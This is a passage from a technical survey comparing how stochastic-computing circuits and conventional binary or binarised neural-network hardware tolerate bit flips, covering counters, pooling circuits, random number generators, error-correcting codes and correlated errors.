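When the flips were in the weights instead, the 8-bit version did about as well as the ordinary network, and only the 16-bit version was clearly less sensitive. An ordinary binarised neuron already adds up hundreds of equally weighted products, so many of its errors cancel without bit-streams. Random fluctuation in the short pixel streams may have offset the small extra benefit of using eight bits per weight.

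Sixteen bits per weight also provide a lot of redundancy, which a majority vote can use better than averaging does. If a designer stores 15 copies of a one-bit weight and takes a majority vote, a flip rate of 10% leaves about one weight in 30,000 wrong. Averaging a bit-stream includes the flipped bits, which shrinks the weight by 20% on average. This shrinkage does not harm a neuron that only checks for a majority of ones, but voting also removes nearly all of the random error.

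*Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* describes a direct test of this alternative by Ardakani, Ardakani and Gross in 2021. On MNIST, stochastic networks were more accurate than binarised ones at every flip rate. Their accuracy stayed above 97% up to a flip rate of about 10%, while that of the binarised networks stayed above 97% only up to a flip rate of at most 5% when both weights and activations were faulty. Giving the binarised networks redundant copies did not close the gap. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, however, binarised networks with redundant copies did better than the stochastic network, but needed extra hardware.

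### AlexNet with protected memory

The circuit by Sim and Lee needs a stream for only one of the two numbers in a multiplication. A counter starts at the weight's value and counts down to zero. Meanwhile, a second counter adds up the bits of the input's stream. A large weight lets more bits through than a small one, so the total is proportional to the product. The stream follows a fixed pattern, and the accuracy of AlexNet without faults was within one percentage point of the floating-point version. (This is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.)

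For the fault test, Sim and Lee flipped bits in the registers that hold the inputs, using the same flip rate for every design, and did not retrain the network. All stochastic versions tolerated the flips better than the conventional one. Sim and Lee published the accuracies only as curves, but these clearly show that a version that processes one stream bit per clock cycle did best. A version that processes 16 bits at once was less tolerant, perhaps because it counts them with unequal weights, much as binary logic does.

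The one-bit version also reloads its input every cycle. Sim and Lee tested whether this mattered by making the 16-bit version reload its input too, and its fault tolerance improved. Even when the simulated flips are random, one fault can cause a repeated error if the hardware keeps the wrong bit from cycle to cycle. Reloading makes faults less likely to hit the same bit position repeatedly, which helps them cancel, though it does not reduce their average number.

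AlexNet is a far more demanding test than MNIST, and the competing design in this comparison did not use floating point. However, Sim and Lee assumed that error correction or hardened circuits protect the memory, so they left out flips in the stored binary weights.

### Tolerance without bit-streams

Part of the tolerance in these tests comes from the network and part from the code. The ternary design separates the two contributions well because it compares two codes in the same network with the same number of bits. At a flip rate of 1% in memory reads, the binary version lost 1.3 points and the all-stream version 0.8, so most of the tolerance came from the network under either code. At 5%, the losses were 16.6 and 4.3 points, and the code accounted for most of the tolerance.

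*Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact account of how a neuron in a binarised network tolerates bit flips. The neuron compares a sum of products, each −1 or 1, with a threshold. One flipped weight moves the sum by 2, so the distance between the sum and the threshold determines how many flips the neuron can always tolerate. If a neuron has 1,024 weights, a threshold at zero and a sum of 40, an attacker who can choose which weights to flip could change its output with 20 flips. Random flips at a rate of 10% hit about 102 weights, but many of their effects cancel. The sum then averages 32 with a standard deviation of 19, and the output stays the same about 95% of the time.

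Training can widen this margin. Buschjäger and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 while flipping 1% to 20% of the bits. Networks with larger margins kept more accuracy under faults. Training with faults takes extra computation and can reduce accuracy when no faults occur. It also helps stochastic networks. When Aygun and colleagues trained with faulty pixels, accuracy at a flip rate of 30% rose by about 30 percentage points.

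In a separate experiment with floating-point triplet networks, Wang and colleagues found that training can work around permanent damage. They fixed the outputs of some neurons throughout training. In the copies of the network that process the anchor and the matching picture, 90% of the output-layer neurons could be stuck while accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. But a few stuck neurons in the third copy could ruin the network by making pictures of different classes seem far apart from the start. Training then stopped before the network had learned to tell the classes apart.

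Bacellar and colleagues tested how the number format affects tolerance to independent bit flips in networks that don't use bit-streams. Their basic network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons, and they ran about 100 trials per flip rate on spoken keywords, machine sounds and two image sets. With 16-bit or 32-bit floating point, accuracy dropped to chance at a flip rate of about 1 in 100,000. Integer weights tolerated considerably higher rates, and one-bit weights remained usable up to about 1 in 1,000.

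Wide networks failed at lower flip rates than narrow ones, and Bacellar and colleagues take this as support for their argument about bias in wide layers. At a flip rate of 1 in 100,000, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy on MNIST, while one with 64 remained robust. But these networks used floating point, and the wide one had 16 times as many weights. On average, about eight flips hit a leading exponent bit in the wide network, compared with half a flip in the narrow one. That difference alone could explain much of the gap in accuracy.

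The most tolerant networks in their tests had no numerical weights. Each neuron in a lookup-table network reads a few bits from the previous layer, uses them as an address and outputs the bit stored there. With six inputs, the table has 64 entries, so flipping one entry changes the output for only one of the 64 possible input patterns. These networks lost about 2% accuracy at a flip rate of 10% and 8% at a rate of 20%, by which point the binarised networks had already failed completely. Their last layer counts votes for each class, so all votes count equally, like the bits in a bit-stream, but the votes come from different neurons rather than from repeated bits of a single value.

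Low precision does not guarantee fault tolerance. *Compression or Corruption?* reports soft-error tests on two accelerators for binarised networks, in which accuracy fell by as much as 75.48% on one and 15.5% on the other. Aygun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report average accuracies for their stochastic networks, and these averages could hide similar drops.

### Stronger baselines

Floating point is a weak baseline because its worst errors come from one bit in 32, and a parity check that needs no extra memory removes most of them. The small devices that stochastic computing is meant for also often use 8-bit integers instead. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes a more realistic baseline, a network with 8-bit weights and inputs and 32-bit accumulators. The test program flips a set number of bits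 across the whole network before each inference. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) tests faults at a lower hardware level by flipping individual registers in a simulated 8-bit accelerator. A stochastic design would have to outperform such a network under the same faults, including faults in the stochastic design's own binary counters.

Most practical integer networks store a scale and an offset for each layer, which convert the integers back to real numbers. Bacellar and colleagues point out that a flip in either one distorts the whole layer. Such flips are rare, though, because the two values take up so few bits. In a layer with 784 inputs and 256 neurons, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset make up about one bit in 40,000. At a flip rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that any of these 40 bits flips is 0.04%. Storing them in triplicate would take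 almost no extra memory.

Protected memory is a harder opponent still. An 8-bit word needs four additional bits for a code that corrects any single error. A bit-stream of similar precision has 256 bits, so a designer who stores streams for the sake of fault tolerance uses 21 times as much memory as the protected word. The code fails only if at least two of the twelve bits flip:

| Flip rate | 8-bit word with an error, unprotected | 12-bit word with two or more errors |
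|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 34% | 12% |

Designers can also protect against faults with less overhead than full correction. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* describes Minerva, a conventional accelerator that saves power by running its memory at a low voltage. Minerva detects and masks faulty bits, which lets it tolerate a fault probability above 1 in 1,000 and reduces power by a factor of 2.7. At such rates, the all-stream ternary design was only slightly better than the unprotected binary design, so protecting the binary design would probably erase the difference.

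The case for using bit-streams is stronger at flip rates of several per cent, where simple correction codes often fail, and in arithmetic circuits, which such codes do not cover. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* also describes tests of a fabricated prototype at reduced voltage. The stochastic circuits gave satisfactory results at 0.55 volts, while the binary circuits failed at 0.8 volts. The lower voltage improved energy efficiency by a further factor of 3.3. Some errors in a chip run at reduced voltage are timing errors, which are often correlated.

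## Faults in number generators, counters and state machines

Multiplication takes up very little of a stochastic network's hardware. In a convolutional layer that Neugebauer designed down to the individual gates, the 1,280 XNOR multipliers make up only about 2% of the roughly 63,000 gates. Comparators in the number generators take up about 30% of the circuit's area, and most of the rest is adders, activation counters and pooling circuits, which work with binary numbers. Most random faults in such a layer will therefore hit something other than a multiplier. This casts doubt on the tolerance argument's assumptions that faults spare the binary circuits and that later circuits do not enlarge errors.

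### Errors that outlast a clock cycle

The output of an AND gate depends only on its present inputs. A combinational circuit is made entirely of such gates. If a fault flips one of its signals, at most the current output bit is wrong, and the error does not carry over to the next clock cycle.

A sequential circuit also contains flip-flops, which are one-bit memory cells that take a new value at each clock tick. The new value depends on the old one, so an error carries over. If a counter is at 5, or 101 in binary, and its leading bit flips, it drops to 1 and then counts 2, 3 and 4. It stays four behind the correct count until a reset or another fault corrects it.

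Neugebauer gives the example of a three-bit counter in which each bit has a 1% chance of flipping per cycle. The counter moves to the correct next number 97% of the time, but the chance of an error-free run drops below one half after 23 cycles and is about 1 in 2,250 after 256 cycles. At the same flip rate, the value of a 256-bit stream shifts by at most 1% of its range on average.

An engineer can calculate the exact effect of faults on a small circuit by modelling it as a Markov chain and tabulating the probability of every transition between states. This becomes impractical for larger circuits, because a circuit with n flip-flops has 2ⁿ states and the table needs an entry for every pair of states. One eight-state activation circuit needs 64 entries, and two in parallel need 4,096. Neugebauer's layer has about 2,000 flip-flops, so he simulated it instead.

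### A layer with flips on every line

The simulated network classifies clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. It has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The circuits under test correspond to the first convolution and the pooling after it. The convolution uses 20 filters, each with 4 × 4 weights. Pooling needs four neighbouring results from each filter, so the hardware computes all four at once, with 80 neuron circuits feeding 20 pooling circuits. 345 number generators turn 25 pixels and 320 weights into streams of 4,096 bits.

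For comparison, Neugebauer built a binary version of the layer with the same 12-bit precision. It reuses one multiplier and one accumulator, and approximates the hyperbolic tangent with five straight segments. This makes it much smaller, at about 17,400 gates and 103 flip-flops.

He then flipped the signal on every line of each circuit with a fixed probability per clock cycle, from one in a million to one in a hundred. The binary network began to lose accuracy at a flip rate of about two in a million, and its accuracy fell sharply at higher rates. The two stochastic versions differed only in the circuit that picks the largest of four streams. One did far better than the binary network, but the other lost accuracy about as fast, and faster over part of the range.

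Equal flip rates were a severe test for the stochastic layer because it has almost four times as many gates as the binary layer and runs for 4,096 cycles. The binary layer needs 1,280 cycles if it computes the same 80 sums one after another, at 16 cycles each. In that case, the stochastic layer has about twelve times as many opportunities for a flip per set of results, which makes the success of its better version more impressive. The comparison would be different for another binary design, such as one with many multipliers working in parallel.

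### Pooling with and without resets

The more tolerant pooling circuit, which Neugebauer calls AMax (approximate maximum), is the segment-based circuit from *SC-DCNN*. In each segment, it outputs the stream that had the most ones in the previous segment. Here each segment lasts 32 cycles, and all four counters then reset to zero.

A flip in one of the counters can make the circuit choose the wrong stream, but only until the next comparison. A single wrong choice affects 32 of 4,096 output bits. Even if the correct stream were all ones and the wrong stream all zeros, the output would change by only 0.016 on the bipolar scale from −1 to 1.

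The other circuit, NMax, is Neugebauer's own design. It finds the maximum more accurately than AMax, because it does not rely on estimates from short segments. Each input has a counter that records how many ones it is behind the current leader, so the leader's counter stands at zero. In each clock cycle, the circuit works as follows:

1. If an input whose counter is at zero has a 1, the output is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
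2. If the output is 1, the counter of every input that has a 0 goes up by one.
3. If the output is 0, the counter of every trailing input that has a 1 goes down by one.

The output has therefore always had exactly as many ones as the leading input. This only works if at least one counter stands at zero, and a single flip can break that rule. Neugebauer illustrates this with three short streams. At the start of cycle 5, a flip changes the counter of stream A from 0 to 4:

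```
Clock cycle              0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
Stream A                 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1     0.5
Stream B                 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0    −0.75
Stream C                 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0    −0.5

Counter A, no fault      0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0
Output, no fault         1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1     0.5

Counter A, with fault    0 1 0 1 0 4 3 2
Output, with fault       1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0    −0.25
```

After the flip, no counter is at zero, so the circuit outputs only zeros while A's counter decreases. The flip has removed three ones from the output, and would have removed a fourth from a longer stream. The counter holds an ordinary binary number, so the damage depends on which bit flips. For 4,096-bit streams, each counter has 12 bits, and the most significant bit is worth 2,048. If that bit flips in the leader's counter, the output can lose up to 2,048 ones, a drop of 1.0 on the bipolar scale. Recovery can take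 anywhere from one cycle to the rest of the computation.

In simulations of the two circuits on their own, AMax tolerated flip rates of up to 1 in 10,000 with only a small increase in bias and spread. NMax already had large errors at 1 in 100,000, and at 1 in 1,000 its output was almost constantly −1, whatever the inputs.

The number of flip-flops largely explains these thresholds. NMax has 48, which together undergo about two flips on average over 4,096 cycles at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 14% of computations have none. AMax has 28 flip-flops and restarts every 32 cycles, so at the same rate fewer than 1% of its segments contain a flip in a flip-flop. These figures exclude flips in the gates between the flip-flops, which add to the total in both designs.

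Without faults, the network reached 91.3% accuracy with NMax and 90.7% with AMax using 32-cycle segments, so the reset lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. AMax is also less than half the size of NMax. A designer who compared only fault-free accuracy would still choose NMax, and would see no reason in the bit-stream format to avoid it.

### Shrinkage in the activation circuit

Each of the 80 neuron circuits ends in the usual up-down counter, which outputs a 1 in the upper half of its range and a 0 in the lower half. Nothing resets this counter during a stream, but its end stops can correct an error. If a counter's highest position is 8 and it moves one step at a time, eight consecutive upward steps bring it to 8 wherever it started, so an earlier flip no longer matters. A strongly positive or negative input sum soon pushes the counter to the correct end, but a sum near zero leaves it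 wandering in the middle, where the error can last longer.

Neugebauer found that flips shift the output of this circuit towards zero. If the correct output is close to 1, the counter should spend nearly all its time in the upper half, so a flip that moves it to the lower half reduces the output. If the correct output is close to −1, flips that move the counter to the upper half raise the output. For an output near zero, the counter spends about as much time in each half, and errors in the two directions largely cancel. The bias therefore grows as the correct output moves away from zero, much as if every output were multiplied by a factor slightly below 1.

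Independent flips in a finished bipolar stream also shrink its value by a constant factor, but here the shrinkage comes from the counter's state. The size of the error depends on which bit flips and on the counter's position. The activation counter has six flip-flops, enough for 64 positions. If its leading bit flips at position 63, the counter falls to 31, just below the midpoint, and the next upward step corrects the output. If the same bit flips at position 32, the counter falls to 0 and needs a net 32 upward steps to correct the output.

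Neugebauer concludes that flips change the function that the layer computes, so the hardware no longer matches the network that the designer trained. This is true, but a nearly uniform reduction is one of the milder changes. The largest of four activations is still the largest after all four have shrunk by 5%, so pooling makes the same choice. The network with AMax contained the same activation circuits and kept its accuracy much better than the binary one. The shrinkage alone was therefore not what ruined the network with NMax. (When the errors come from late signals instead of random flips, the activation circuit becomes the weakest part of the layer.)

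### Why most number generators recover

The number generators in Neugebauer's layer hold their state for the entire stream, as NMax does, but flips hardly affect the values of the resulting streams. A 12-bit shift register with feedback steps through a fixed loop of 4,095 numbers, every 12-bit number except zero. A flip moves it to a different point on the loop, and it continues from there. Every later random number differs from what it would have been, as do many later bits of the stream, but the stream's value depends only on how many ones it contains.

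The jump makes the register repeat one part of the loop and skip another. Both parts look like random samples of the same numbers, so they produce similar shares of ones. In a stream of 4,096 bits, the number of ones typically changes by a few dozen at most. Moghadam and colleagues correctly warn that a flip in the register changes every later bit, but their warning overstates the effect on the stream's value.

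The exception is a register of this type that contains only zeros. It stays at zero, and because zero is smaller than any positive weight, the comparator outputs only ones. In Neugebauer's simulations, this made the values of a few streams far too high at flip rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 100, these outliers disappeared because another flip soon made the register nonzero again.

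Only 12 of the 4,095 nonzero states contain a single 1 and are therefore one flip away from zero. At a flip rate of 1 in 10,000, the calculated chance of a register getting stuck during a stream is roughly 1 in 800, and it stays stuck for about 830 cycles on average. At 1 in 100, registers get stuck much more often but escape after about eight cycles.

A stuck register can affect many weights at once. To save space, the layer's 345 generators share 32 registers, and one register can serve the same position in all 20 filters. If it stops at zero, all 20 weights take the value 1. Some designs also depend on precise alignment between streams, for example because they use sequences that together cover the range very evenly. Neugebauer warns that a single error may make such a computation highly inaccurate, even though each stream still has nearly the right number of ones.

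### The 2026 generator tests

Other kinds of generator are much more fragile. In November 2026, Moghadam and colleagues published tests of five designs that turn an 8-bit number into a 256-bit stream. Three of them convert truly random bits, in which ones and zeros are equally likely, into a stream with the desired share of ones.

The simplest method, called block extraction, reads eight random bits as a number and compares it with the target, as a conventional generator does. Each output bit uses eight fresh random bits, so the circuit has no state that could carry an error forward.

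The counter-based design needs only one random bit per output bit. To encode 0.75 in 256 bits, the output must contain 192 ones. A window of 256 random bits contains about 128, so the circuit loads 64 into a counter and turns the first 64 zeros into ones as the counter runs down. It passes the remaining bits through unchanged. If the counter's leading bit flips right after loading, the counter drops from 64 to 0, the circuit changes no bits, and the stream encodes about 0.5 instead of 0.75.

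The third design passes the random bits through a chain of eight majority gates, each of which outputs the value shared by at least two of its three inputs. Each gate handles one bit of the target and brings the share of ones closer to the target. The other two designs generate a Sobol sequence. One uses a comparator and the other uses a state machine, a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states.

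The researchers flipped the input and output bits of every component at rates of up to 30%. The mean absolute errors, in percent of the range from 0 to 1, were:

| Injected noise | Counter-based | Majority gates | Block extraction | Sobol, comparator | Sobol, state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.43 | 2.35 | 1.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 14.3 | 4.06 | 2.14 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 19.7 | 11.6 | 4.35 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
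| 10% | 20.7 | 16.9 | 7.51 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 21.4 | 24.4 | 19.1 | 15.1 | 21.8 |

A generator that ignored its target and always produced 0.5 would have an average error of 25% if the targets were spread evenly. At 1% noise, the counter-based design already has more than half that error. This is not surprising if each bit of its seven-bit counter is exposed in every cycle, because the counter then suffers about 18 flips during one window.

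A circuit without state can still be sensitive to faults. The majority gates are purely combinational, yet their error rises much faster than that of block extraction. The chain has eight gates, and a flip at any of them can reach the output. A flip at the last gate, which handles the target's leading bit, has the greatest effect. Tolerance therefore depends on the number of places where a fault can occur as well as on how long the fault lasts.

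Moghadam and colleagues consider block extraction the most tolerant design at low noise, because its error rises by only 0.17 points at 1% noise, while that of the Sobol generator with a comparator rises by 0.91. This measure favours generators that are inaccurate to begin with. Independent flips at a rate of 1% shift a stream's value by half a point on average, which adds little to the error of a stream that already scatters by about two points but is large compared with an initial error of 0.19. The Sobol generator with a comparator was more accurate at every noise level in the test. A flip in the Sobol generator's state probably changes all later numbers but still leaves them spread fairly evenly over the range, so most of the damage averages out.

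These tests measured how accurately a stream encodes a number, not how accurately a network classifies pictures. An error of 14% in every weight and activation would presumably be serious, but it is hard to tell from the same test whether a difference between 1.1% and 2.14% would matter. The noise levels are also far higher than in Neugebauer's simulations, where the binary network began to fail at 2 flips in a million.

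### Remedies at the circuit level

Periodic resets are the remedy with the best evidence, since the two pooling circuits differ mainly in whether they use them. A shorter interval between resets limits the effect of each flip but leaves fewer bits for estimating which stream is largest. Shorter intervals did not reduce AMax's accuracy in fault-free tests, where it was 90.7% with segments of 32 or 64 cycles and 90.4% with 256. Sim and Lee's gain from reloading an input register rests on the same principle. Resets do not suit NMax's counters or the counter that converts a stream back to a binary number, because these must run through the entire stream.

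Another approach is to store the state itself in equally weighted bits. *High-Accuracy and Fault Tolerant Stochastic Inner Product Design* (Haselmayr, Wiesinger and Lunglmayr, 2018) applies this to an adder that represents each number as the difference between two streams, so it can output 1, 0 or −1 in each cycle. If the inputs sum to a value outside this range, the adder saves the surplus for later cycles. Earlier designs kept the surplus in small binary counters, but this one keeps it as a row of ones in a shift register. A bit flip in the register changes the surplus by one, while a flip in a four-bit counter can change it by eight.

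The researchers compared the two approaches on sums of 16 products, with streams of 10,000 bits and the same initial error of 0.02. When they flipped bits at random in the registers or counters, the design with shift registers was much more robust. They attribute this mainly to the registers, but the number of exposed bits probably contributed. The older design adds the 16 inputs in a tree of 15 adders, which have about 60 counter bits in total, while the new design has a single accumulator with two six-bit registers. However, the new design handles the inputs one after another, so it produces output bits at a sixteenth of the speed unless several copies work in parallel.

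Activation circuits have a similar weakness. In *On State Assignment of Finite State Machines*, Fukuda, Ichihara and colleagues (2016) identified the memory elements as the vulnerable part of stochastic circuits built from state machines. In *State Encoding with Stochastic Numbers*, the Hiroshima group (Ichihara, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) proposed encoding the states as stochastic numbers and reported better tolerance of transient faults. They also discussed approximating the state transitions to limit the additional area.

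Equally weighted encoding needs more bits, which offsets part of its benefit. An activation counter with 64 positions needs six binary bits or 63 equally weighted ones. If every bit flips at the same rate, the expected total movement is the same in both versions, as it is for a stream and a binary word. The equally weighted version replaces rare large jumps with frequent small ones, which helps as long as the counter can absorb small disturbances at the ends of its range. Haselmayr and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off because their register needed only six bits.

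An option that needs less hardware is to keep the binary code but choose more carefully which code stands for which state. With the usual numbering of eight states, one flip can turn state 0 (000) into state 4 (100). In a Gray code, neighbouring states always differ by one bit, but one flip can still move the circuit from one end of its range to the other, because the first and last states are 000 and 100. The average jump from one flip is 2⅓ positions in both codes.

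A designer can change which states get the dangerous jumps by choosing the states' codes. According to Fukuda and colleagues, a good choice depends on how the distance between two states compares with the number of bits in which their codes differ, and on which states produce a 1. A jump between two states with the same output does less immediate harm than a jump across the midpoint. Ichihara, Fukuda and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Fault Tolerant State Assignment for Stochastic Computing*, confirmed that the choice of codes considerably affects tolerance and developed a search procedure that finds nearly optimal codes.

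Some state machines also leave codes unused. A machine with five states needs three bits, for example, so three of the eight possible codes are unassigned, and a bit flip can put the circuit into one of them. Ichihara, Fukuda and Inoue (2021), in *A Design of Reliable Linear FSMs with Equivalent States in Stochastic Computing*, made every spare code behave like one of the original states, which improved fault tolerance without additional hardware.

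Neugebauer recommends number generators that cannot get stuck at zero. His own alternative scrambles the register's output with a small substitution table like those used in encryption. It is more than twice as large as a simple generator, but two can replace the 32 shared registers, so the complete layer is about the same size. Under random flips, networks with either generator had almost the same accuracy, so the dead state at zero did little harm in this network. Because 345 streams share the two generators, an error in one of them also reaches more of the layer.

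Designers can change the network as well as the circuits. Neugebauer suggests replacing the hyperbolic tangent with a rectified linear unit that cuts off values above 1. This unit sets negative values to zero by taking the larger of the input and zero, which an AMax circuit with its regular resets can compute. He notes that this change may lower accuracy in fault-free operation. He did not simulate a network redesigned in this way, and the tests of adders and state machines measured the accuracy of individual circuits. It is not yet known how much these remedies would improve a complete network, separately or together.

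A network can also avoid most of the problem by keeping little state. For example, the all-stream ternary design by Zhang and colleagues has no activation counter in which an error could persist.

### Image-processing circuits without memory

Much of the reputation of stochastic computing for fault tolerance comes from circuits of this simpler sort. Alaghi, Li and Hayes (2013), in *Stochastic Circuits for Real-Time Image-Processing Applications*, designed an edge detector for chips that combine light sensors with processing, such as retinal implants. It examines a square of four pixels and averages the differences along the two diagonals:

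```
z  =  ½ ( |top left − bottom right|  +  |top right − bottom left| )
```

The edge detector needs only two XOR gates and a multiplexer. The four pixel streams are generated from the same random numbers, so their ones overlap as much as possible. An XOR gate outputs a 1 only where its inputs differ. Because of this overlap, its share of ones equals the difference between the two pixels. An earlier stochastic edge detector calculated the differences with sequential circuits and was more than 20 times larger.

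The chip also avoids much of the usual binary logic at its input. Converting stored binary numbers to streams and back can take up to 80% of a stochastic circuit's area. Here, a comparator compares each sensor's voltage directly with a random voltage and outputs the stream. The random voltage still comes from a shift register, and a binary counter still adds up the result.

Chen and colleagues show results for edge detection with noise rates of 5%, 10% and 20% in the input data. Conventional circuits failed at noise levels where the stochastic version still produced acceptable images. Noisy input is a different problem from a faulty circuit, but the stochastic edge detector also did better in their gate-level test, which used a flip rate of about 2%.

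Edge detection also tolerates large errors in its output. Suppose that 20% of the bits in each pixel stream flip independently. In a uniform part of the picture, where the output should be 0, an XOR gate outputs 1 whenever exactly one of its two inputs has flipped. This happens 32% of the time, so the background rises to 0.32. The strongest possible edge falls from 1 to 0.68. Both values are badly wrong, but the edge is still about twice as bright as the background, so a viewer can easily see it. A neural network, by contrast, passes its values through further layers trained on the original scale.

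*An Architecture for Fault Tolerant Computation* describes a reconfigurable stochastic design that needed less area than conventional hardware on a collection of image-processing tasks and was much more tolerant of bit flips. Its output deteriorated gradually, even with very large numbers of errors.

Not every stochastic circuit with memory is fragile. *A Reconfigurable Architecture with Sequential Logic* describes a later version that replaced the combinational logic with state machines, saving up to 30% of the area and 40% of the energy. Like the earlier version, it was much more tolerant of bit flips than conventional binary designs and deteriorated gradually. AMax also contains memory and tolerates flips well. NMax and the counter-based generator differ because one flip can change a stored count by a large amount, and nothing reliably corrects the count before the stream is nearly over.

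Stochastic circuits for image processing also worked satisfactorily when Alaghi, Chan and colleagues (2015) aggressively lowered the voltage or raised the clock frequency in *Optimizing Stochastic Circuits for Accuracy-Energy Tradeoffs*. The resulting timing errors tend to recur on the slowest signal paths.

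## Correlated streams and correlated faults

Timing errors recur on the same signal paths, so the bit flips they cause are not independent. These correlated errors weaken the averaging that makes a long stream reliable. The streams that a circuit combines can also be correlated with one another, which can produce a wrong result even when the circuit has no faults.

### Correct inputs and a wrong product

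An AND gate multiplies two streams correctly only if their ones coincide as often as they would by chance. Here are three pairs of streams in which every stream has the value 0.5:

| Overlap | Stream X | Stream Y | X AND Y | Output | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected by chance | 11110000 | 11001100 | 11000000 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All ones coincide | 11110000 | 11110000 | 11110000 | 0.5 | 1 |
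| No ones coincide | 11110000 | 00001111 | 00000000 | 0 | −1 |

Every input value is right, yet only the first product is.

The last column gives the stochastic computing correlation (SCC), the usual measure of overlap. For two streams of N bits, let a be the number of positions where both have a 1, b where only X has a 1, c where only Y has a 1, and d where both have a 0. Then

```
if ad > bc:   SCC = (ad − bc) / [ N·min(a + b, a + c) − (a + b)(a + c) ]
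otherwise:    SCC = (ad − bc) / [ (a + b)(a + c) − N·max(a − d, 0) ]
```

The numerator is zero when the overlap equals the amount expected by chance. The denominator is the largest magnitude the numerator can have for streams with those values, so SCC ranges from −1 to 1.

*Mitigating the Correlation Problem in Multi-Layer Stochastic Circuits* (Hoffend and Hayes, 2023) explains that the output changes linearly with SCC between the extremes. An SCC of 0.1 moves the product of 0.5 and 0.5 a tenth of the way from 0.25 to 0.5, to 0.275. In bipolar encoding, the same two streams both represent 0, and an XNOR gate outputs 0.1 instead of 0. This error matters for networks with many weights near zero.

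The SCC of any one pair of streams is rarely exactly zero. When Moghadam and colleagues generated pairs of 256-bit streams from separate random numbers, the SCC averaged zero but had a standard deviation of about 0.3. This scatter raises some products and lowers others, so the errors average out. But a correlation built into the circuit always acts in the same direction, and Hoffend and Hayes point out that longer streams do not remove the resulting error.

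Neugebauer demonstrated this with two fault-free versions of a filter that smooths a heart signal, using streams of 65,536 bits. When a single shift register supplied all the random numbers, with its bits in a different order for each input that needed its own sequence, the mean squared error was 0.0027. His own generator, which scrambles the register's output, reduced the error to 0.000007.

Some circuits need correlated streams. An AND gate returns the smaller of its two inputs when their SCC is 1, and the XOR gates in the stochastic edge detector also rely on an SCC of 1. Random faults do extra damage in these circuits because they reduce the overlap between the streams. Suppose that two identical streams of value 0.5 enter an AND gate and that 5% of the bits in each stream flip independently. Each stream still has an average value of 0.5, but the output falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. If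 the flips hit both streams in the same cycles, the streams remain identical and the average output stays at 0.5.

### Streams from a shared source

Random number generators take up so much of a chip that designers often share one among several streams. *Energy-efficient stochastic computing with superparamagnetic tunnel junctions* (2019) distinguishes the correlation caused by this sharing from the correlation that arises when two signals with a common origin meet again later in the circuit. According to the paper, taking several random numbers from one large shift register gives streams with 1.5 to 2 times as much correlation as using separate registers.

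The paper's network shows why this is a problem for neurons with many inputs. Each neuron is a single OR gate, which outputs a 1 if any input is 1 and so performs the addition and the activation function together. With 100 inputs of 0.01 each, the output is 0.63 if the inputs are independent but only 0.01 if all their ones coincide. Earlier networks of this type stayed small because their shift registers could not supply enough independent streams. The paper proposes tiny magnetic devices that switch at random, one for each random bit.

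Designs that add with a parallel counter are less sensitive to correlation between streams. The average count equals the sum of the input values whether or not the streams have ones in the same cycles, although the count fluctuates more from cycle to cycle when they do. The multiplications before the counter still need independent inputs.

Sharing a generator also spreads faults. In Neugebauer's layer, one stuck register makes 20 weights wrong at once, but each belongs to a different filter, so each filter has only one wrong weight among its 16. If the same register served all 16 weights of one filter, their errors would add up in a single sum. Which streams share a generator therefore affects fault tolerance as well as accuracy.

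### Averaging errors that strike together

A long stream has a small spread because its errors are independent and partly cancel. Suppose that each of N bits contributes an error with variance v, and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

```
v × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N
```

With r = 0, this is the familiar v/N. With N = 1,024 and r = 0.01, the bracket is 11.23, so the stream averages its errors only as well as about 91 independent bits would. The same calculation for other cases gives these equivalent numbers of independent bits:

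| Stream length | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 204 | 72 | 9.7 |
| 1,024 | 506 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 4,096 | 804 | 98 | 10.0 |

With a correlation of r between bits, a stream of any length is no more precise than 1/r independent bits. For a 1,024-bit stream at a flip rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.01 raises the spread from 0.007 to 0.023. This is still less than the bias of 0.04 that independent flips cause in a stream of value 0.9.

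The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, which can be much smaller than the correlation between flips. Flipping a 1 lowers the stream's value and flipping a 0 raises it. If flips tend to coincide but don't depend on the bit values, a stream with as many ones as zeros gets errors in both directions, and they largely cancel. In a stream with a value of 0.9, nine out of ten flips lower the value, so errors are nearly two thirds as strongly correlated as the flips.

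Correlation between faults can reduce output error. If a fault flips both inputs of an XNOR multiplier in the same cycle, the output does not change, because it depends only on whether the inputs match. Independent flips at the same rate would shrink the product's magnitude.

### Bursts and stuck bits

If a multi-bit upset inverts all eight bits of a binary word, the value 0.9 becomes about 0.1. A burst of eight neighbouring flips changes the value of a 256-bit stream by at most 8/256, or about 0.03. If the stream's bits are in random order and its value is near 0.5, the typical change is only about 0.01, because flipped ones and flipped zeros partly cancel. In a thermometer code, which puts all the ones first, the flips rarely cancel because neighbouring bits are nearly always equal. Both kinds of stream tolerate a single burst far better than the binary word, but they have 32 times as many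 cells that particles can strike.

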